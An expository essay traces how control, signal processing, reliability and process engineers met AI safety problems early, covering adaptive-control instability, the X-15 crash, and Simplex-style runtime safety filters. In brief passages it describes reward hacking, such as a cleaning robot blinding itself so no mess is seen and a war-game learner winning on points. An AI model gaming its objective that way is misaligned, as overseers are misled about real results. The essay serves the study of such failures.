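# How control, signal processing, reliability and process engineers came to AI safety problems on their own

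## What did each field mean by safety, and when did learned components reach it?

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing harm. It became a named research field in the 2010s, mostly among people who worked on machine learning or philosophy. By then, engineers in older disciplines had spent decades putting self-adjusting and data-driven parts into aircraft, refineries, telephone equipment and sensors. They had run into several of the problems that AI safety researchers later took up, and had written about them in their own journals and vocabulary. Much of this work came from control engineering, signal processing, reliability engineering and process systems engineering.

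In a house with central heating, the house and its boiler are the plant, the physical system that someone wants to control. A thermostat measures the room temperature, switches the boiler on or off, and measures again. This repeated cycle of measuring and acting is a closed loop. An old thermostat follows only rules that its designer wrote, but a newer one may use a few weeks of data to estimate how long the house takes to warm up, and start the boiler accordingly. That estimate is a learned component, a part whose behaviour comes from data or from adjustment during operation. It works well until the owners add a room with large windows. The old data then no longer describe the house, and because the thermostat acts on its estimate, it starts the boiler too late and the house is cold in the morning.

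### The four engineering fields

Control engineers build the controllers in such loops, from ship steering to autopilots. *Control* (Åström and Kumar, 2014) traces the modern field to the centrifugal governor, which holds an engine's speed steady. James Watt patented it for the steam engine in 1788, and by 1868 England had more than 75,000 governors. Feedback let engineers make good systems from bad components, but it could also cause instability, making a machine swing further and further from its set speed. Instability is the field's oldest meaning of failure. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes stability, which is whether a system settles towards a resting point, from safety, which is whether it respects its constraints (a pressure limit, say, or a distance from other cars) now and at every future moment. *Human-AI Safety* (Bajcsy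 and Fisac, 2024) shows why the future matters with the example of a car speeding towards stopped traffic. Accelerating breaks no constraint yet, but within moments no amount of braking will prevent the crash.

Learned components reached control in the 1950s. Autopilots with fixed settings could not handle the wide range of conditions in which fast aircraft flew. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021) recounts that by 1958 engineers had published rules by which a controller could adjust its own settings while running. The field's standards have stayed strict. Schoellig and colleagues tabulate what each family of modern learning methods can guarantee in a closed loop, and they enter "none intrinsic" for model-free reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns by trial and reward without a model of the system it controls.

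Signal processing engineers build methods for extracting a wanted signal from a noisy measurement, as in telephone echo cancellers and radar receivers. For them, failure is usually statistical. An estimate strays too far from the truth, or a detector misses its target or raises false alarms, and the harm comes when a person or controller acts on the output. Learned components came early to this field too. Around 1960 the American engineer Bernard Widrow developed filters that tuned their own weights from incoming data. According to Annaswamy and Fradkov, a rule much like that of the first adaptive controllers was central to this work, which also helped to found neural networks. From the late 1990s, engineers who hid ownership marks in images and sound recordings faced another kind of failure, because opponents deliberately altered signals to defeat the detector.

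Reliability engineers estimate how often products, mostly other people's, will fail, and they plan the tests, maintenance and duplicate parts that make failures rarer. The discipline grew out of trouble with military electronics in the 1940s and 1950s. Its central quantity is R(t), the probability that an item still performs its required function after a time t under stated conditions, so a failure is any departure from that function, harmful or harmless. Safety engineers, who work alongside them, start with the hazard, a system state that can lead to an accident under some conditions. A boiler valve that opens on every command is perfectly reliable, but a house with that valve is still dangerous if the commands are wrong. The computer scientist Nancy Leveson built her 1995 book *Safeware* around this difference and treated safety as a property of whole systems. Learned components reached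 the field late, around the 1990s, when neural networks began to come up for approval in aircraft and industrial plants. They fitted poorly with methods designed for parts that wear out or for software specified in advance.

Process systems engineers use mathematical models to design and run refineries and chemical works. They model the reactions, use an optimiser to choose profitable temperatures and flows, and design controllers that keep the plant at those settings. Failures range from a product outside its specification to a breached pressure limit or a runaway reaction. Much of their worry is about the model, because the optimiser's predictions about the plant can be no more accurate than the model they come from. Chemical engineers began using neural networks as models around 1990, and by 1992 they had a network that could check whether an input resembled its training data.

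### The alignment community and its five problems

The alignment community consists of researchers, mostly in machine learning and philosophy, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend. Its origins look quite different from those of the engineering fields. *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (Dean, Gilbert and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a field that grew out of AI research, borrowed much from economics and game theory, and centred on the fear that AI systems could become capable of endangering society.

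Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, turned part of that concern into problems on which machine learning researchers could run experiments. They wrote about accidents, by which they meant cases where a designer had an objective in mind and the system produced harmful and unexpected results. This happens, they noted, in almost any engineering discipline. They explained five problems with an imaginary robot that cleans an office:

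- Side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room. The designer can add a penalty for broken vases, but an office holds too many things to list.
- Reward hacking: a robot that earns its reward when no mess is in view switches off its own vision, or covers the mess with something opaque.
- Scalable oversight: the robot should throw away a sweet wrapper and keep a stray phone, and it cannot ask the staff about every object it finds.
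- Safe exploration: the robot should experiment with ways of mopping, but never by putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
- Distributional shift: a robot that learned its trade on factory floors brings the same harsh cleaning materials to an office, or meets its first pet and washes it with soap.

A control engineer's notation helps to place these problems. In Schoellig and colleagues' formulation, a controller should minimise an objective J while keeping g(x, u) ≤ 0, where x is the state of the plant, u is the controller's action and g collects the constraints. Reward hacking occurs when J is wrong in a way that the system can exploit. Side effects come from things that the designer left out of both J and g. Scalable oversight is the problem of working with a J that people can evaluate only slowly or at great expense. Safe exploration requires g(x, u) ≤ 0 to hold while the controller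 is still learning, and distributional shift is a mismatch between the data used to develop the controller and the plant it controls.

Engineers had their longest head start on exploration and distributional shift. Amodei and colleagues acknowledged a sizable literature on both and found less earlier work on side effects and reward hacking. This difference is roughly what one would expect. A control engineer can often take the constraints from physics, such as the pressure at which a vessel bursts, and then check whether the controller stays within them. Alignment researchers start by doubting that anyone can write down the objective and the constraints correctly.

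The two groups can therefore mean different things by "safety". Bajcsy and Fisac try to combine the meanings by treating human values as the objective and human needs as hard constraints, which makes safety the continued satisfaction of a person's critical needs. In their example, a chatbot helps a child prepare food. If it recommends "a bowl" without specifying a microwave-safe one, the child may later put a metal bowl in the microwave. They admit that nobody can list all such constraints by hand, so their approach also faces the problem of the vase.

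### How two fields come to hold the same idea

When an engineering idea and an alignment idea look alike, there are at least three possible histories.

Independent development means that two fields reached the idea with no traceable borrowing. Control theory's own history includes a well-documented case. Edward Routh published a general test for stability in 1877, after the physicist James Clerk Maxwell brought him the problem. Adolf Hurwitz published another in 1895 for a colleague in Zurich who was designing water turbines. Åström and Kumar report that neither man knew of the other's work and that they used different mathematics. Engineers now call the result the Routh–Hurwitz criterion.

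Descent from a shared source means that both fields took the idea, directly or through intermediaries, from the same earlier work. Acknowledged borrowing means that an author takes a method from another field and credits it. For example, Bajcsy and Fisac extend the safety filter to conversations between people and AI systems. A safety filter is a control module that checks a proposed action and changes it if it would lead to trouble.

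Dates, reference lists and vocabulary can help to tell these histories apart, but each has a weakness. Dates can rule out a direction of influence, because a paper cannot borrow from one that does not exist yet, but they cannot prove that a later paper borrowed from an earlier one. Reference lists show only what authors chose to credit. An idea may have travelled uncited through a textbook, a teacher or a colleague, and a citation may record a resemblance noticed afterwards. *Concrete Problems* contains examples of both borrowing and resemblance. It proposes reachability analysis, which computes the states a system can reach or avoid, as a possible tool for acting cautiously under uncertainty, and this is at least a plan to borrow. It says only that letting a system explore freely inside a region known to be safe "seems related to" H-infinity control, a method for designing against worst-case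 disturbances.

Vocabulary is the most suggestive evidence of contact between fields, but also the easiest to misread. Two fields have probably been in contact if they share an unusual term, and probably have not if they use different words for the same thing. However, *When control meets large language models* (2026) cites a control paper from the 1960s with "reinforcement learning" in its title, decades before most machine learning researchers used the phrase. Psychologists used "reinforcement" before either control engineers or machine learning researchers did, so the shared term need not mean that one group took it from the other.

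The best evidence for independence would be early dates on both sides, no citations in either direction and different words for the same thing. Dean and colleagues come close to claiming independence for whole communities when they say that AI safety and human-in-the-loop autonomy, the branch of robotics and control that includes people in the system, lack a common origin. A particular idea could still have passed between them.

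### Wiener's 1960 essay as a shared source

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is the obvious candidate for a common ancestor. His wartime work on prediction gave signal processing one of its standard filters, and his 1948 book *Cybernetics* treated control and communication in animals and machines as one subject. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) attacked the common belief that a machine must always remain under its maker's control because it can do only what its maker put in. He pointed out that after 10 to 20 hours of play, checkers programs of the day could beat their programmers.

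Wiener had already described much of the 2016 list. In one of his examples, a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity carries out that wrong objective exactly and bankrupts its owner with bottles that can't be sold. He also considered a learning machine that decides when to launch a nuclear attack. It could not learn from real wars, because enough wars to train it would probably have wiped out humanity, and weapons would change faster than experience accumulated. It would have to train on war games instead. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points even if the country did not survive. In later terms, the example involves unsafe exploration, distributional shift and reward hacking.

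On oversight, he argued as a control engineer would that human action is feedback and that feedback needs timely information. He compared the operator of a fast machine to a patient with ataxia, who has sound muscles but cannot stand without sensing their position. Likewise, an operator may have a working off switch but not know when to use it until it is too late.

Alignment researchers do cite Wiener's essay. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) opens with its warning that "the purpose put into the machine" had better be the one we really desire, and *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) quotes the same sentence. Both print "interfere effectively" where *Science* printed "efficiently interfere", and both omit the same passage from the middle, as happens when writers copy from each other or from a common intermediary.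 The omitted passage contains the control engineer's point about time, that the machine's action may be too fast and irrevocable for anyone to intervene.

There is less evidence of Wiener's influence on the control side. Bajcsy and Fisac cite his essay, but in 2024 and as a landmark in the history of AI, while *When control meets large language models* cites *Cybernetics*. The adaptive controllers of the 1950s predate the essay, so it cannot have influenced them, though *Cybernetics*, which came earlier, might have. Wiener's influence is doubtful even in the alignment community. *Concrete Problems* does not cite him. *Norbert Wiener's paper Some Moral and Technical Consequences* was posted on LessWrong, an online forum that hosted much early discussion of AI risk. It remarks on how strongly the essay overlapped with themes already under discussion there, which suggests that the writer had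 only recently found it. Both sides now acknowledge Wiener as a source, but there is little evidence that either got its problems from him.

The table pairs engineering concepts with their nearest alignment counterparts. The pairs show only resemblance, and each date is for an early published treatment, not necessarily the first. The year 2016 recurs because *Concrete Problems* gathered many of the alignment terms.

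| Engineering concept | Field and date | Alignment counterpart | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive control: learning while the plant runs | Control, 1958 | Safe exploration | 2016 |
| Reachability analysis and safety filters | Control, late 1990s | Limiting a learner to actions from which a trusted policy can recover | 2016 |
| Detecting extrapolation | Process systems, 1992 | Distributional shift | 2016 |
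| Attacks on watermark detectors | Signal processing, late 1990s | Adversarial examples | 2013 |
| Plant-model mismatch in optimisation | Process systems, 1970s | Reward hacking | 2016 |
| Human supervision of automation that is usually right | Control and psychology, 1983 | Scalable oversight | 2016 |
| Limits of testing for very rare failures | Reliability, 1993 | Statistical assurances about how often a model fails | 2016 |
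| Hazard analysis | Process systems and reliability, 1960s | Side effects | 2016 |
| Safety case for offshore oil platforms | Safety engineering, 1992 | Safety case for an AI system | 2024 |

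## Why did controllers that learn while running become unstable?

The adaptive controllers of the 1950s added a second loop around the ordinary feedback loop. The second loop measured how well the controller's corrections were working and changed the controller itself. Either loop could become unstable, and each could disturb the other, in ways that control engineers took about thirty years to work out.

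### The MIT rule

Whitaker and colleagues published the best-known early learning rule in 1958, and engineers came to call it the MIT rule. The designer first writes down a reference model, a simple equation for how the aircraft ought to respond to the pilot's stick. The error e is the difference between the aircraft's response and the model's. If θ is an adjustable setting, such as the controller's gain (how strongly it reacts to a given error), then the rule is

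dθ/dt = −γ · e · ∂e/∂θ

where γ is a positive number that sets the speed of learning. The derivative ∂e/∂θ is the change in the error for a small increase in θ. If a higher θ would make a positive error larger, the rule lowers θ. This is gradient descent on ½e², the principle by which people still train neural networks.

In flight, however, every change in θ alters the aircraft's motion and therefore the next error. The aircraft takes time to respond, so the error at any moment partly reflects settings that the controller has already changed. Someone adjusting a shower at the end of a long pipe has the same trouble, and keeps making the water too hot and then too cold. Annaswamy and Fradkov report that engineers soon found the MIT rule could destabilise a loop if the lag between measuring the error and adjusting the parameter was long enough. A small γ makes this less likely, but the controller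 may then adapt too slowly for a fast aircraft, whose flight conditions change within minutes.

### The X-15 crash

The most famous early adaptive controller, Honeywell's MH-96, did not use gradients. It flew on one of the three X-15s, rocket planes that NASA and the US Air Force used to study flight at several times the speed of sound. Its designers wanted the highest gain the aircraft could tolerate, because a high gain makes the response follow the reference model closely. According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), the MH-96 raised the gain until the loop began to oscillate, at the edge of instability, and then adjusted the gain to keep the oscillation below a preset size.

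This worked well on most of its 65 flights. NASA found that the aircraft responded in nearly the same way across almost all aerodynamic conditions, and that the designers had not needed to know its aerodynamics accurately in advance. But the gain sometimes exceeded the limit for stability, and the aircraft's motions then diverged. High altitude was also a problem because the air there is too thin for the control surfaces to have much effect, so the gains climbed to their maximum.

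Barshi, Statler and Orr, in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, reconstruct the flight of 15 November 1967. One minute after launch, arcing in the motor of an onboard experiment disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for almost three minutes. The aircraft drifted off its heading and went into a spin, then came out after three turns into an inverted dive. Seven seconds later the MH-96 entered a limit cycle, a self-sustaining oscillation, which drove the control surfaces to the limits of their travel as fast as they could move. The aircraft began to break up 17 seconds after that, and the pilot, Major Michael Adams, died.

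Analysts disagree about how much to blame the controller. In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky simulated the flight with an 80% loss of effectiveness in one control surface. The simulation reproduced the drift, the dive and the limit cycle, but not the recovery from the spin. A modern adaptive controller completed the same simulated flight, and they concluded that all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have been safe with modern controllers. One simulated failure is not enough to support that conclusion, especially since they had to assume how the electrical fault affected the aircraft.

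Barshi and colleagues blame a wider set of causes. The electrical fault started the accident, and ground controllers told Adams that he was in good shape although they had evidence of malfunctions. He probably confused the two display modes of a critical instrument, and he seems to have forgotten to disengage the MH-96 when he switched to manual control. So the adaptive controller probably did not cause the loss of control, but Barshi and colleagues attribute the destruction of the aircraft, which had just come out of its spin, to the controller's oscillation. Engineers already knew that the MH-96 tended to oscillate near maximum gain. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes the accident as the only one in aerospace to have killed a crew member on a vehicle with adaptive flight control.

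### Lyapunov's method, and a proof that leaves out the wind

During the 1960s, theorists began to replace the MIT rule with learning rules they could prove stable. They used a method from the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov, in which the designer looks for a quantity V that behaves like energy in a system with friction. V is zero at the desired state, positive everywhere else, and never increases. For an adaptive controller, V includes both the tracking error and the error in the parameters, and the designer picks a learning rule that keeps V from growing. Annaswamy and Fradkov credit several Western authors with this step and note that Vladimir Yakubovich, in the Soviet Union, independently worked on the same problem for systems that move in discrete steps.

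A very small example shows how the method works. Let x be an aircraft's deviation from its course, u the controller's action and d a steady push from the wind:

- plant: x′ = u + d
- controller: u = −kx
- learning rule: k′ = x²

The gain k rises for as long as there is any deviation. Suppose first that there is no wind, so d = 0. Choose any positive number k\* and let V = ½x² + ½(k − k\*)². Then

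V′ = x(−kx) + (k − k\*)x² = −k\*x²

which is never positive. The deviation dies away, k settles at some finite value, and the proof is complete.

Now let d = 1. The derivative becomes V′ = −k\*x² + x, which is positive whenever x lies between 0 and 1/k\*, so the proof no longer holds for small deviations. The controller balances the wind when kx = 1, which leaves a deviation of about 1/k. The learning rule then becomes k′ = 1/k², and its solution is k ≈ ∛(3t). The gain never stops growing:

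| Time (seconds) | Gain k | Deviation x |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.1 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 6.7 | 0.15 |
| 1,000 | 14.4 | 0.069 |
| 1,290 | 15.7 | 0.064 |

This idealised plant is stable at any positive gain, so anyone who watched only the deviation would be right to conclude that learning was going well. But suppose that the sensor and actuator together take 0.1 seconds, so that the controller always acts on a slightly old measurement. The loop is then stable only while the gain times the delay is less than π/2, which means k must stay below about 15.7. The gain reaches that limit after roughly 1,290 seconds, or 21 minutes, when performance looks better than it ever has. After that, x oscillates with growing amplitude, and because x² cannot be negative, each swing raises the gain further.

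### Rohrs's counterexample

The published proofs assumed that the designer knew the plant's order, roughly the number of quantities needed to describe its state. Real plants always have some fast behaviour, like the 0.1-second delay, that the designer's equations leave out. *Robustness of Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1982) tested a wide class of adaptive algorithms on plants with such unmodelled dynamics and with disturbances.

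In the example that became standard in textbooks, the designer models the plant as y′ + y = 2u. The real plant also contains a fast lag, written 229/(s² + 30s + 229), where s stands for differentiation. At low gain the two behave almost identically. But under simple proportional feedback, the designer's model is stable at every positive gain, while the real plant is unstable above a gain of about 17. An adaptive rule derived from the designer's model has nothing to stop it from raising the gain past 17, much as an optimiser with a wrong model has nothing to keep it within the real plant's limits.

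*Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1983) traced the instability to two "infinite-gain operators", parts of the loop that can turn a bounded signal into an unbounded one. The step from x to k in the wind example is one, because a small deviation that never disappears will eventually push the gain past any limit. Pilots' commands could also set off the instability if they were sine waves at particular frequencies. The work upset people, and when a journal published the 1985 version, its editor noted that the paper had "spurred much discussion" for years and added a commentary by Karl Åström, one of the field's leading figures.

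### Bursting and persistent excitation

In the wind example the gain drifts in one direction until the loop fails for good. Engineers also saw adaptive loops that ran quietly for a long time, broke into violent oscillation and then became quiet again. They called this bursting. Annaswamy and Fradkov explain it with an example that Brian Anderson published in 1985, in which a controller with two adjustable settings, θ₁ and θ₂, has to hold an output y at 1. With the plant's own constants set to 1 for simplicity, each step of the loop is

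y(next) = (1 − θ₁) · y + θ₂

The ideal settings are θ₁ = θ₂ = 1, which bring the output y to 1 in a single step. But once y is 1, any pair of equal settings keeps it there. While the loop is quiet in this way, its data can't distinguish (1, 1) from (1.9, 1.9), and small disturbances can push the settings along this line without any visible effect. Once the settings pass 2, the factor 1 − θ₁ is below −1, so any small deviation grows and changes sign at each step. At 2.1, a deviation of 0.01 would exceed 1 within about 50 steps if the settings stayed there. But the oscillation gives the learning rule the data it lacked, and the rule moves the settings back to a stable pair. The loop then becomes quiet, and the drift can start again.

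What the quiet loop lacks is persistent excitation. Let φ be the vector of signals that multiply the unknown parameters, here (−y, 1). The signals are persistently exciting if there are a time T and a number α > 0 such that, for every starting time t,

∫ φφᵀ dτ ≥ αI, with the integral running from t to t + T

where I is the identity matrix. In words, every window of length T must contain at least a fixed amount of information about every combination of the parameters. At any single instant φ gives information about only one combination, so it has to keep changing direction. In Anderson's quiet loop φ is always (−1, 1), which gives no information about raising both settings by the same amount, and that is exactly how they drift.

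Annaswamy and Fradkov stress that a controller can track well without persistent excitation. It can therefore work for a long time with the wrong parameters. Worse, good control tends to remove the fluctuations that the controller could use to learn better parameters.

Bursting later appeared in the AI safety literature. Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, use it as an early example of how a more complex technology brings failures that its operators don't understand. They add that designers had no way of predicting it. That may be true of the engineers who first encountered it, but by the mid-1980s control theorists could state the conditions under which it happens.

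### Repairs

Engineers responded by changing the learning rules. The table applies three common repairs to the wind example, where the gain must stay below 15.7.

| Repair | Change to the learning rule | Result with d = 1 | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead zone | No learning while the deviation is under 0.1 | Gain stops at 10 | If the wind is twice as strong, the gain heads for 20 |
| Leakage | k′ = x² − 0.001k | Gain settles at 10 | In calm air the gain leaks away and the controller has to learn it again |
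| Projection | Never let k exceed 12 | Gain stops at 12 | The designer must know a safe limit in advance |

Each repair requires some outside knowledge, either of the size of the disturbance or of what the plant can tolerate. Each also replaces the guarantee that the error will vanish with a weaker one, that it will stay bounded. Annaswamy and Fradkov point out that leakage is closely related to regularisation in machine learning, where people add a penalty on large weights to the training objective.

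The other option is to keep the learning rule unchanged and supply the excitation. If the commands vary enough relative to the size of the disturbances, the parameters stay bounded. But the operator then has to accept constant, deliberate changes to how the aircraft or reactor is running.

### Dual control and safe exploration

The Soviet control theorist Alexander Feldbaum described this dilemma in 1960, well before Rohrs or Anderson. He called it dual control, because the controller of an uncertain plant must both act cautiously, to avoid damage, and probe the plant, to reduce the uncertainty.

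Suppose a controller wants to bring x to zero in one step, and its action u will change x by b·u. It does not know b exactly, but has an estimate m with variance σ². The expected squared error is x² + 2mxu + (m² + σ²)u², and the action that minimises it is

u = −mx / (m² + σ²)

A controller that treated its estimate as exact would choose −x/m. With m = 1 and σ = 1, the cautious action is half as large, and with σ = 3 it is a tenth. But a tiny action in a noisy plant reveals almost nothing about b, so a controller that is only cautious may keep taking small actions forever without improving its estimate. A larger action would make control worse at first but better later, because it would improve the estimate. The best policy has to weigh these effects over the whole future, and for most realistic plants nobody can compute it. Annaswamy and Fradkov say that researchers in adaptive control mostly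 settled for making the loop stable first, then estimating the parameters, and optimising last.

Feldbaum's problem is a forerunner of exploration in machine learning, where a system must choose between actions it knows are good and actions it might learn from. It matches safe exploration less closely. Feldbaum's caution comes from averaging over possible losses, so a small risk of serious damage can be worth taking if the information is valuable enough. Amodei and colleagues wanted a cleaning robot that never puts a wet mop in an electrical outlet, however much it might learn. The stability proofs come closer to this in one way, because they hold from the first moment of learning. But they typically guarantee only that the signals stay finite, and a finite value can still be more than the wing can bear.

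### NASA's later flight tests

NASA continued to flight-test adaptive controllers, and in the 2000s it flew a modified F-15 whose controller used a neural network as its adaptive part. Engineers held one of the tail surfaces fixed to imitate damage, and the network changed its weights in flight to bring the aircraft's response back towards a reference model. Adaptation generally improved the response in pitch, but pilots encountered a tendency to oscillate in roll. The pilot supervised the network and could switch it off.

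The Learn-to-Fly project aimed to replace much of the usual cycle of wind-tunnel tests and redesign with an aircraft that models its own aerodynamics in flight. *L1 Adaptive Control with Switched Reference Models* (Snyder, Zhao and Hovakimyan, 2021) describes trials on a small unmanned aeroplane. A regression model, rather than a neural network, updated its estimate of the aerodynamics five times a second. A baseline controller used the estimate to cancel unwanted motions. An adaptive controller then corrected for the remaining gap between the predicted and measured response, using a filter that let it adapt quickly without making the control loop fragile.

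The aircraft also added small sine waves to the commands for its control surfaces, designed so that the learner could separate the effect of each surface. In simulation, Snyder and colleagues encountered the conflict Feldbaum had described sixty years earlier, because a controller that rejected disturbances too well made the aerodynamic model harder to identify.

The hardest tests added a hidden feedback loop that made the aircraft unstable in pitch, while the learner started from a model of a stable aircraft. The system recovered after a couple of oscillations and was tracking its commands well within a few seconds. A human pilot flying the same unstable aircraft remotely could barely control it, even with the stick pushed almost to its limit.

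The flights were impressive, but the evidence has two gaps. The team never let the autopilot fly the destabilised aircraft without the adaptive correction, because that was too dangerous, so the trials cannot show how much the correction contributed. The stability proof also did not cover the flights, because its pitch analysis required at least 2.15 seconds between model changes and the aircraft could change its model every 0.2 seconds. Snyder and colleagues suggest that this condition is stricter than necessary and that the model settled soon after learning began. The final protection was a safety pilot on the ground, who handled take-off and landing and could take over at any time, much as a backup controller would.

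### How far the parallel with trained models goes

Reinforcement learning is the part of machine learning closest to adaptive control. Researchers had connected the two fields by 1992, when Richard Sutton and colleagues published *Reinforcement Learning Is Direct Adaptive Optimal Control*. That was more than twenty years before *Concrete Problems* listed safe exploration, so it is hard to call that problem an independent discovery.

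Anderson's example carries over best to trained models. Good performance shows only that a system's parameters are right for the situations that have tested them. Two trained models can do equally well on familiar inputs and behave very differently on new ones, for the same reason that (1, 1) and (1.9, 1.9) look alike in a quiet loop. Distributional shift exposes the existing difference, as the disturbance does in bursting.

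But many trained models, including most language models, have fixed weights while people use them, so the weights cannot drift during a conversation as k drifts in the wind. A closer comparison is with systems that developers retrain on data that earlier versions helped to produce.

The mathematics also transfers poorly to large neural networks. Anderson's controller has two parameters, while large language models have billions, and no realistic set of data would excite every combination of them. The standard proofs also need the unknown parameters to enter the equations linearly. Annaswamy and Fradkov report that when control engineers used deep networks and wanted a stability proof, they usually let only the outermost layer learn and froze the rest. Very few results cover networks whose inner layers also adapt.

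An adaptive controller's greatest advantage is its reference model, which specifies the response the designer wanted. At every instant, the controller can subtract that response from the actual one to get a reliable measure of its error. Nobody has such a model for an honest answer or a well-cleaned office, so alignment researchers have to learn the reference from human judgements. If that reference is mistaken, even a perfectly stable learner would follow it as closely as a correct one.

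## How can an unverified controller be used without trusting it?

The safety pilot in NASA's Learn-to-Fly trials only had to take over while a person could still land the aeroplane, and did not need to know whether the learning controller was right. The computer scientist Lui Sha's Simplex architecture, which he described in a 2001 article, is a general design built on the same principle. A complex, unverified controller runs the plant most of the time. A simple, verified controller is kept in reserve, and verified switching logic selects which one has control.

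### The Simplex architecture

In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha explains the design using the example of sorting a list, where the result must be correct and preferably fast. If engineers have verified BubbleSort, which is slow, but cannot verify a faster program, they can still use the faster one. A small verified module lets it rearrange the items but not add, delete or alter any, then checks in a single pass whether the list is in order. If the list is not in order, or the fast program misses its deadline, BubbleSort sorts the list instead. The output is therefore correct whatever the fast program does, and Sha notes that this would hold even if a person replaced the fast program.

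A controller's output is harder to check, because nobody can tell by looking at a single rudder movement whether it was correct. But the switching logic can calculate what state the movement would leave the aircraft in. Under Sha's rule, it rejects any command that might take the aircraft to a state the simple controller could not stabilise, and accepts every other command without judging whether it is correct.

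The recovery region is the set of states that the simple controller can handle. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Foo's lecture slides on Sha's article, describes how designers find it. The plant's limits on speed, angle or temperature enclose a set of admissible states. Switching to the simple controller at the edge of that set would be too late, like braking just before a wall. So the designer uses a Lyapunov function for the simple controller, the energy-like quantity from the stability proofs of the 1960s, to find the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the limits. If the simple controller takes over anywhere inside this ellipsoid, the state stays inside and moves towards the set point.

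The complex controller can then contain almost anything, including a neural network. Sha's group built an online laboratory where people could upload their own software to balance a real inverted pendulum. Users could put bugs in their software on purpose, and Simplex would take back control before the pendulum fell.

Sha's precedent is the Boeing 777. Boeing wrote sophisticated new control software for it and used the 747's control laws, which had been in service for more than 25 years, as a secondary controller. According to Sha, the 777 is meant to always fly within the region that the old control laws can stabilise. (Chemical plants similarly have shutdown systems that work independently of the ordinary controls.) The precedent shows that aircraft makers accepted the principle before Sha named it, but it is weaker evidence about learned components, since engineers designed both of the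 777's controllers by hand.

Engineers could instead have several teams write the same program and use the majority answer. Sha used a small model to show how this can reduce reliability. In the model, a program's reliability is e^(−C/E), where C is its complexity and E is the effort spent on it. With C = 1 and E = 10, a single program has a reliability of 0.90. If three teams each get a third of the effort, their programs have a reliability of 0.74, and a majority vote reaches only 0.83, even if their mistakes are independent. But if a perfect test detects wrong answers so that the next program can take over, the same three programs reach 0.98. Perfect tests are rare, as Foo's slides acknowledge, so the model mainly supports spending effort on the test and on a dependable fallback.

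Simplex also depends on a model of the plant. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha (2018) point out in *RSimplex* that physical damage can change the plant so much that the old recovery region is no longer valid. Their example is an inverted pendulum on a cart whose damaged wheels add friction. They add a monitor that estimates how far the plant differs from its model, and the system switches to a more robust backup when the estimate passes a threshold. One of the backups they propose is an adaptive controller of the type flown in Learn-to-Fly, so the trusted part is then a self-adjusting component. Their proof requires known bounds on the damage's effects, and sensors and actuators that still work.

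### A backup that nobody has verified

For many nonlinear plants, engineers have no standard way to build a verified backup controller. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) removed the need for one by moving the verification to run time.

In their version, the advanced controller proposes a single command. The backup controller tries to extend it into a plan ending in a state that is safe indefinitely, such as a car parked at the roadside. A decision module then simulates the plan. If every state in the plan is acceptable, the module stores the plan and carries out its first command. If the plan fails the check, or the check takes too long, the module carries out the next command of the plan it had already stored.

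The safety proof is short. The system starts with a safe plan and only ever replaces it with another safe plan, so it always has one, whatever the two controllers do. A decision module that rejected every new plan would also satisfy this theorem, so Mehmood and colleagues proved a second result: the advanced controller keeps full control if its commands are always recoverable and the backup controller and decision module are as good as they can be.

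They tested the design on simulated F-16s that started evenly spaced around a circle and flew towards its centre. The backup was a set of neural networks that other engineers had built to compress a collision-avoidance table of hundreds of gigabytes. That table was designed for encounters between two aircraft.

| Aircraft | Closest approach with the networks alone | Closest approach with black-box Simplex (required: 1,500 feet) |
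|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 feet | 1,602 feet |
| 4 | 5,342 feet | 1,600 feet |
| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 feet |

With four aircraft, the networks were safe on their own but turned the aircraft much further off course than necessary. With fifteen, the aircraft flew in a pattern like a roundabout, which nobody had programmed.

A margin of half a foot is possible only because the decision module predicted the flights with the same model that generated them. Real aircraft would need allowances for wind and sensor error. Mehmood and colleagues included such allowances in a separate test with seven simple robots, where the extra computation took about two milliseconds. Simulating the F-16s takes much more computation. The simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for one aircraft, so it would run less than four times faster for fifteen aircraft simulated one after another. Checking a one-minute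 plan would then take about 16 seconds, while the controllers chose a new action every two seconds. The aircraft would remain safe if checks finished late, but the advanced controller would have little influence.

### The safe set

A recovery region is defined for a particular backup controller. The safe set is more general because it contains every state from which some available action can still prevent every specified failure.

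Take a car that travels at 30 m/s towards stopped traffic 100 m ahead and can brake at up to 6 m/s². At speed v it needs v²/12 metres to stop, which is 75 m here. The margin is therefore

h = gap − v²/12 = 100 − 75 = 25 m

and the car is in the safe set as long as h is not negative. For a timid backup controller that never brakes harder than 3 m/s², the stopping distance would be 150 m. The car would then be outside that controller's recovery region although it is still in the safe set.

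In a 2022 review, *Safe Learning in Robotics*, Lukas Brunke, Angela Schoellig and colleagues formally stated the general problem of learning to control a plant safely. Here too the controller should minimise J within constraints, but under uncertainty. The plant follows x(next) = f(x, u, w), where w is a disturbance and the designer knows f only in part. The controller u = π(x) must satisfy the safety constraints c(x, u, w) ≤ 0.

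They distinguish three levels of safety. At the strictest level, the constraints hold for every disturbance within stated bounds. At the middle level, they hold with at least a chosen probability. At the weakest, the controller is penalized for violating them, which encourages safety but doesn't guarantee it. The three main kinds of safety filter are all designed to reach the strictest level, at least when the designer's model is right.

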